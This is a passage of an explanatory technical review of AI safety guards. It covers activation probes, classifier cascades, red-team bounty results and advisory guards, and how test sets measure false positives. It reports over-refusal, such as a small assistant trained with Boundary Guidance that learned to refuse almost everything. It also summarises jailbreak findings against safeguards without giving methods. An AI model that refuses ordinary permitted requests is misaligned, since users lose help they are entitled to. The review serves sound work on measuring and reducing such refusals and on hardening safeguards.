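L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z_t)), with w_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_s)

where y is 1 if the whole exchange is harmful and 0 if it is not, σ turns z_t into a probability, BCE is the logistic loss, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions s in the exchange. The weights w_t concentrate training on the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. A harmless answer therefore corrects the probe mainly at its most alarming point, as with the earlier answer classifier. In a harmful answer that opens innocently, the opening gets little weight, so the probe isn't pushed to treat innocent openings as harmful.

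In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to get past the safeguards, the probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, though Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many more. This means the probe is weakest on the hard negatives that matter most to chemists and biologists.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The final score combines the two:

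z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives a harmless chemistry question +2 and the classifier gives it −4, the final score is −0.7, below zero. But if the classifier gives it only −1, the final score is +0.65. The probe's mistakes therefore still affect the final score in the second stage, unlike in the simple cascade above, where the second stage uses only the second classifier's score.

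Anthropic's team combined the scores because the probe and the classifier make different errors. The two agreed less in how they ranked attack attempts than two separate classifiers did, and their average caught more attacks than either alone. In Karne's tests, by contrast, averaging usually failed to beat the best single monitor. Karne's probes had trained on only 3,000 general prompts, whereas Anthropic's probe and classifier had trained on data for the same narrow subject. Anthropic's team also chose the weights that worked best on the test data, although equal weights worked almost as well.

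### Refusals, cost and red-team findings

The table compares the four systems. A serious failure means that one method got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Refusals on production traffic | Relative cost | Serious failures found | Failures per million red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 |
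| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, but it refuses more traffic than either of the two systems before it. The difference between 0.036% and 0.050% is 140 refusals per million prompts. Some refusals are correct, so the FPR is slightly lower than the refusal rate in each row. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of it.

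Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's chemical-weapons system in 2025. The cascade and the probe do not explain most of that drop, because the older design in their own comparison refused only 0.073%. The classifiers' thresholds, training data and traffic had also changed. The final system's rate in the table comes from a month of running on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic without blocking anything, while the other rates come from each system's first week in use.

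The differences in robustness are uncertain because there were few serious failures. If the final system were no more robust than the oldest one, red-teamers would find about 3.7 failures in 198,000 queries on average, and would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The conditions also changed, as the team raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions for the last two systems, and protected different Claude models.

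Red-teamers in the bounty programme found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the oldest system. They found one against the exchange classifier and none against the two cascades, and spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Experts outside the programme, however, found such methods against the two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that generating training data targeted at the intended boundary, including harmless examples, could reduce false positives further, even after these design changes.

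### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google has also deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, a subject with many hard negatives. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes. If it is at or above the upper one, the system flags the prompt immediately. Only prompts between the two go to a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a decision.

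This avoids further review of the clearest cases, but it also means that a harmless prompt scoring above the upper threshold isn't reviewed again. The design works only if the probe's most confident predictions are reliable. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe can't block anything without the classifier's involvement.

Kramár and colleagues separate two groups of harmless prompts, much as HaloGuard's developers do. "Overtriggering" data consists of ordinary prompts unrelated to cybersecurity, such as coding requests and chats with personal information removed. The hard negatives are harmless cybersecurity prompts that resemble attacks. Some are short, such as a request to explain how a past data breach happened or to check code for weaknesses. Others are generated conversations that develop like a multi-turn attack but never become harmful.

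The team trained the probes on both groups. They took the ordinary training prompts from one Google product and the test prompts from another, so that the probes couldn't score well by recognising one product's traffic. The ordinary test set has 33,132 prompts. The hard-negative sets are far smaller, and the published percentages are consistent with 149 short prompts and 61 conversations.

The next table gives results for individual classifiers. The team chose the rolling-average probe for further experiments. The searched probe comes from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. The Gemini models received only a prompt describing the task.

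| Classifier | FPR, ordinary prompts | FPR, short hard negatives | FPR, longer hard negatives | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-average probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Searched probe | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 9.7% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 16.0% |

Every classifier flagged hard negatives far more often than ordinary prompts. The rolling-average probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short attacks, but the probe flagged about ten of the 149 short hard negatives and Flash about 21. The probe had a higher FPR than Flash on ordinary prompts. At these rates, the probe would produce fewer false positives overall than Flash only if short hard negatives made up more than about 5% of an operator's harmless traffic.

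Kramár and colleagues deliberately favoured ordinary users when they set each probe's threshold. They minimised a weighted error in which a false positive on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false positive on a hard negative. The data they used to choose thresholds contained no hard negatives. They consider it acceptable to flag a hard negative occasionally, but an operator whose users work in security might not.

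Very long prompts caused a different kind of false positive. Some probes use the highest score at any point in the text, and a stray high score is more likely in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. One such probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. A probe that averaged over the whole text flagged none of them but missed 88% of the attacks hidden in long prompts. The rolling-average probe, which uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts and missed 3.0% of the attacks.

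Kramár and colleagues report only the weighted error for the cascade, so its FPR on hard negatives is unknown. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model made the results worse, presumably because the probe was more often right than the language model about the prompts it was sure of. The uncertainty ranges for most of these results overlap.

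### People as the last stage

A person can be the final stage of a cascade only if the automatic stages remove enough false positives to leave a small number of flags. The cascade in the worked example leaves 5,926 flags per million prompts. If a reviewer took two minutes over each, the work would take about 198 hours, or 25 eight-hour shifts. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's final system, the same traffic would produce 500 flags, which would take about two shifts.

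Suppose the reviewers confirmed 5% of the flags on harmless prompts and 95% of the flags on harmful ones. About 250 false positives and 884 harmful prompts would remain flagged, which raises precision from 16% to 78% but lowers recall from 93.1% to 88.4%. Human review also takes longer than a chat user will wait, so in a chat service the automatic decision usually has to come first. The reviewer can later correct it, restore an account or supply a training label.

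Real reviewers' error rates depend on the question they answer. In Karne's study, two people independently labelled 300 of Gemma's answers to harmful requests as complying, refusing or deflecting. Their agreement was 0.95 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each agreed less with the automatic judge (0.60 and 0.63), mainly because they labelled some answers as complying that the judge had labelled as deflecting. Labelling these answers is easier than deciding whether a borderline prompt is harmful, on which WildGuard's annotators agreed only moderately. Neither group reviewed a live queue of flags, where nearly every case is harmless and reviewers are under time pressure.

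### Warning the assistant instead of blocking

False positives do less damage if a flag doesn't lead to a refusal. Anthropic, for example, passes flagged requests to a weaker model. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) propose a guard that writes a label and a short explanation. The system adds the explanation to the start of the user's prompt, and the assistant then answers under its own rules. If the guard wrongly flags a factual question about reproduction, the assistant can still answer it.

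GuardAdvisor correctly classified 95.1% of harmless test prompts and 86.0% of harmful ones, compared with 91.7% and 89.1% for WildGuard. GuardAdvisor's answers counted as correct only if its explanation also matched its label. The choice of training data had a large effect. After ordinary fine-tuning, the guard got only 69.0% of harmless prompts right but 97.8% of harmful ones. Reinforcement learning on data with balanced categories, including harmless datasets the guard had not trained on before, produced the final figures. Much of the reduction in false positives therefore came from a trade-off with recall, which fell by almost 12 points.

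There is little evidence that warnings reduce over-refusal. Huang and colleagues give two example questions that an ordinary guard refused and the warned assistant handled, but they don't measure a refusal rate. On noisy or misspelt prompts, a model acting as judge preferred GPT-4o-mini's answers with the guard's advice in 63% of cases and its answers without the advice in 34%. On prompts that test whether the assistant admits its limits, the figures were 69% and 28%. A guard would have little reason to block these harmless prompts, so the results don't show how the warned assistant handles harmful ones.

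Safety then depends on whether the assistant heeds the warning. The paper gives a mathematical argument that warnings do not reduce safety, but acknowledges that the argument relies on approximations. An operator would probably still want to block content involving weapons or similar dangers.

The delay is small. GuardAdvisor took about 22 milliseconds, and Huang and colleagues estimate that the method adds 2–3% to the response time when one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and 8–10% when one in ten is. These estimates include a second answer only for harmful prompts, but false positives would also trigger one, so the true delay would be longer.

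### Training the assistant to avoid borderline answers

An operator can also change the assistant so that the guard has fewer difficult cases to judge. Developers often train an assistant to avoid being blocked by its guard, but this can encourage answers that only just pass. Small errors in the guard's score then decide whether a harmless answer is blocked or a harmful one gets through. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose Boundary Guidance, which rewards the assistant for answers that score far from the threshold on either side:

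R = u + |t − 0.5|

Here u is a separate model's rating of how useful the answer is, t is the guard's score, and 0.5 is the threshold. The second term is 0.05 for an answer with a score of 0.55, and 0.45 for an answer with a score of 0.05 or 0.95. Rewarding a clearly harmful answer is acceptable because the guard will block it before the user sees it.

Ball and Haupt tested this on four assistants protected by Llama Guard 2, using harmless prompts, harmful prompts and jailbreak attempts. GPT-4.1 rated what the user would see for helpfulness, from 1 to 4, and for harmfulness, where 0 is harmless. Blocked answers received the lowest score on both scales. With the full reward, harmfulness fell for all four assistants, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Average helpfulness changed by between −0.05 and +0.13.

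The effect on over-refusal is clearest in the ratings for harmless prompts alone. The table lists these ratings for a version of the method without the usefulness term.

| Assistant | Helpfulness on harmless prompts, before | Change | Harmfulness on all prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 3.14 | −1.90 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 3.55 | +0.06 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
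| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 3.46 | +0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 3.58 | +0.04 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The smallest assistant learned to refuse almost everything, since a refusal is the easiest way to get a score far from the threshold. For the others, Boundary Guidance reduced harm sharply but made answers to harmless prompts only slightly more helpful. It may have done less to reduce over-refusal because the unmodified systems already scored well on harmless prompts, most of which were ordinary instructions and not hard negatives.

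The method also depends on the quality of the guard. When Ball and Haupt trained the 7-billion-parameter assistant against ShieldGemma's 2-billion-parameter version, average helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. Each result comes from a single training run with answers of at most 96 tokens. If the guard confidently misclassifies some kind of harm, the method could teach the assistant to produce more of it. Ball and Haupt also leave open what happens when an operator replaces the guard. Retraining a guard on new hard negatives raises the same question, since its decision boundary may move away from the one the assistant learned to avoid.

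## How far test sets can measure a fall in false positives

Most claims that a method cut false positives rest on a few small public test sets. People dispute some of the labels, and many guards have trained on similar text. The sets also contain far more borderline prompts than ordinary traffic does, so even an accurate result may be a poor guide to false positives in daily use.

### Small test sets

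Arbiter, the guard that compares a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt, flagged 12 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, an FPR of 4.8%. Another 250 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count. The Wilson formula gives a range for the true rate. If a guard flags a share p of n prompts, the limits of the range are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

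where z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval, which would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests.

| Harmless prompts flagged, of 250 | FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–1.5% |
| 6 | 2.4% | 1.1–5.1% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 2.2–7.2% |
| 12 | 4.8% | 2.8–8.2% |

Even a guard that flags nothing on XSTest could have a true FPR of 1.5% on such prompts, or 15 in every 1,000.

Two guards may really differ even if their intervals overlap, because both judge the same prompts. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which their verdicts differ. Suppose a new guard flags six harmless prompts instead of 12. If it corrects six old errors and makes no new ones, the chance of a split at least this uneven between two equally good guards is 3%, the same as six coin tosses all landing the same way. If it corrects seven errors and makes one new one, the chance is 7%, which most researchers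 would consider inconclusive. So XSTest can only just detect a halving of the FPR at this level. With separate samples, a researcher would need about 940 harmless prompts per guard for an 80% chance of detecting the same change.

These calculations assume that the guard's errors are independent. XSTest's harmless prompts fall into ten categories of about 25 each, and a guard that misreads one figure of speech will probably misread others, so the interval is too narrow.

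### Disputed labels

An FPR also depends on which prompts the annotators called harmless. Rao and colleagues had three people label every item in WildGuard's test set and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over the items, and Pₑ is the share that would agree if annotators assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa was 0.72 for refusals, 0.55 for harm in the prompt and 0.50 for harm in the answer.

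If half the prompts were harmful, the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean that pairs of annotators agreed 77.5% of the time. Three people choosing between two labels either all agree or split two to one, so they would have split on about a third of the prompts. The team used the majority label and removed items on which no two annotators agreed. They then ran GPT-4 on the set and inspected the items where it disagreed with the label. This check can't find mistakes that GPT-4 shared with the annotators. GPT-4 had also labelled much of WildGuard's training data, so any corrections it prompted may have moved the test labels closer to the definition of harm that WildGuard had learned.

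Some developers review their own guard's apparent errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a review of 1,420 of them, from two rounds of testing in English. The reviewers, whom the paper doesn't identify, compared each one with HaloGuard's constitution. They judged 731 (51.5%) to be mistakes in the test's labels, 648 (45.6%) real errors by the guard and 41 (2.9%) unclear.

The reviewers judged the label wrong for 77% of the harmful prompts that the guard had apparently missed, such as "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". They judged it wrong for only 3% of the false positives, so by the developers' own account almost all of HaloGuard's false positives are real. After the corrections, the smaller HaloGuard's share of missed harmful prompts fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its FPR fell from 4.3% to 3.2%. The FPR fell mainly because relabelling increased the number of harmless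 prompts, while the number of false positives barely changed.

The paper calls the corrected figures conservative because the reviewers did not check every error and still counted unclear cases as errors. But a review limited to apparent errors can only remove errors from the count. If annotators often label harmless prompts as harmful, the guard probably flagged some of those prompts too, and those flags counted as correct in the test.

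Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled harmless, and a guard misses 95 of the first group and flags 43 of the second. With the reviewers' percentages, the corrected false positive rate is 42 of 1,072, or 3.9%. If 3% of the 905 flags counted as correct were also on mislabelled harmless prompts, they would add 27 false positives. The rate would then be 69 of 1,099, or 6.3%, which is higher than the 4.3% measured before the review.

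Suleymanov and colleagues audited the labels of eight test sets after their debate system, CourtGuard, disagreed with some of the labels. They changed a label only if all three human auditors accepted CourtGuard's reasoning. They changed the largest shares of labels in BeaverTails (14.67%) and ToxicChat (14.44%). The table covers all 1,785 test items and uses FPRs calculated from the published counts.

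| Guard | F1, original labels | F1, new labels | FPR, original labels | FPR, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard with gpt-oss-20b | 84.5 | 89.9 | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| WildGuard | 83.4 | 87.4 | 19.6% | 16.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.8 | 81.8 | 8.3% | 5.2% |

All three FPRs fell by three or four points without any change to the guards. CourtGuard's F1 lead over WildGuard also grew from 1.1 to 2.5 points.

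Many of the labels were correct under the original annotators' rules. ToxicChat's labels apply to what users write, and some of its conversations contain no answer from the assistant. CourtGuard judges the answer, and an empty answer can't help anyone cause harm. HarmBench's labels record whether an attack produced a clear instance of the harmful behaviour, while the audit checked whether the answer broke a written policy. Other label changes involved borderline cases. BeaverTails' annotators agreed on only about 82% of their safety labels.

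Developers who relabel their own guard's errors have an interest in the result, and the auditors in this case had read the guard's arguments. The same doubt applies to the corrected scores for GuardReasoner. A fairer audit would have outside reviewers, who had not seen any guard's verdict, relabel a random sample of the whole test set, including items the guard apparently got right.

### Familiar prompts

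A guard can also do well on a test because it has trained on similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that each of four guards classified correctly.

| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts |
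|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is mostly in recall, because 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful. It classified 49 of the new prompts correctly, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the harmful ones, or 29% to 36%, compared with about 90% of the public harmful prompts. The ten new harmless prompts are too few to show whether the guard also flags unfamiliar harmless text more often.

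Young suspects that some guards had trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that the experiment can't prove it. The new prompts are also less explicit, and their writer may have favoured styles they expected to get past guards. The margin of error on the new set is about 8 points, far less than the 57-point drop.

PIGuard provides better evidence of familiarity with harmless text, because its false positives fell much more on a test made like its training data than on an independent one.

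A good score on XSTest is weak evidence that false positives have fallen in general if the guard was trained on data modelled on XSTest. A guard that trains on thousands of harmless questions about killing computer processes and nonsense discrimination may learn only that these kinds of question are harmless. It can then pass nearly all of XSTest and still flag a nurse's question about lethal doses, which resembles none of its training examples. Removing exact copies of test prompts from the training data doesn't prevent this, because the guard can learn the categories from other examples. A developer could test for this by leaving one category out of the training data and measuring the false positive rate on that category.

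This applies to WildGuard, whose contrast prompts follow XSTest's categories. It also applies to HaloGuard, whose listed sources include 9,928 records described as safe XSTest material and 11,035 described as unsafe. XSTest has only 450 prompts, so most of these records must be variants or repeats.

Developers don't always recognise such overlaps. PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages, consists partly of translations from WildGuardMix, and HaloGuard's listed training data includes 49,550 records from WildGuard's data. *HaloGuard 1.0* nevertheless describes the test as genuinely different from the guard's training data because the two come from separate English sources. The test prompts may all be new to the guard, but many come from a source whose style and labels it has learned.

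### The same F1 with different false positive rates

F1 can hide a change in false positives completely. Written in terms of the four counts, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

so a false positive and a missed harmful text lower it equally, and harmless texts that pass don't affect it. A guard can therefore make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other while its F1 stays the same. This happened in the tests by Suleymanov and colleagues, shown here with the original labels. The voting system combines the scores of three copies of Llama 3 70B, which judge each text independently.

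| System | Harmful texts missed, of 817 | Harmless texts flagged, of 968 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 96 (11.8%) | 190 (19.6%) | 83.4 |
| Voting system | 184 (22.5%) | 72 (7.4%) | 83.2 |

Replacing WildGuard with the voting system would barely change F1, but the voting system would flag 62% fewer harmless texts and miss nearly twice as many harmful ones. Reporting only the F1 or only the drop in false positives would therefore mislead readers.

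### Borderline prompts and ordinary traffic

The FPR that users experience is an average over all their harmless prompts:

FPR = h · FPR on borderline prompts + (1 − h) · FPR on ordinary prompts

where h is the borderline share of harmless traffic. Suppose that new training data cut a guard's FPR on borderline prompts from 20% to 5% but raised it on ordinary prompts from 0.3% to 0.5%.

| Borderline share of harmless traffic | Overall FPR before | Overall FPR after |
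|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.55% |
| 10% | 2.27% | 0.95% |

The same guard would flag slightly more harmless prompts than before in a general assistant, but less than half as many in a service for users such as security staff. XSTest would show only the fall in false positives from 20% to 5%. An increase in false positives on ordinary prompts is a realistic risk, as Karne found with the guard trained on no everyday text.

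### Designing a sound experiment

To test whether hard negatives reduce false positives, a developer needs to change only the hard negatives in the training data, then measure false positives and false negatives on text the guard was not trained on.

1. Train two versions of the guard on the same harmful data. One version also trains on the hard negatives, and the other on the same number of ordinary harmless texts. Repeat each training run several times with different random seeds, because results vary between runs.
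2. Collect a new set of borderline prompts after fixing the training data. The writers should not have seen the hard negatives, and the set should include subjects and styles that the training data lack. It also needs harmful counterparts, to show whether the guard still catches them.
3. Have at least three people label the set under a written policy without seeing any guard's verdict. Report results with and without the prompts on which they disagreed.
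4. Draw two separate samples of recent traffic, and have people check the prompts that the guards flag. Use one sample to set each version's threshold, for example at an FPR of 1%, and the other to confirm that rate.
5. At those thresholds, compare the versions' FPR on the borderline set and their recall on several kinds of harmful text, including requests that the assistant would answer.

The sets also need to be large enough to give narrow intervals. An FPR of 4.8% would have an interval of 3.9% to 5.8% on 2,000 harmless borderline prompts, compared with 2.8% to 8.2% on XSTest. An FPR of 1% on 10,000 harmless prompts from traffic would have an interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%.

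If the version trained with hard negatives flags fewer borderline prompts at the same FPR on traffic, with no loss of recall, the hard negatives improved the classifier. If its recall also falls, the developer should raise the threshold of the version trained without them until the two have the same recall, then compare their FPRs again. The operator could have gained any advantage that disappears in this comparison by raising the threshold, without retraining.

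Karne's study comes closest to this design, but it measured false positives on borderline text mainly with XSTest's 250 prompts. It also had no comparison version trained with 1,350 extra ordinary prompts instead of the OR-Bench prompts. Anthropic's test of the harmless constitution also lacked this kind of comparison.
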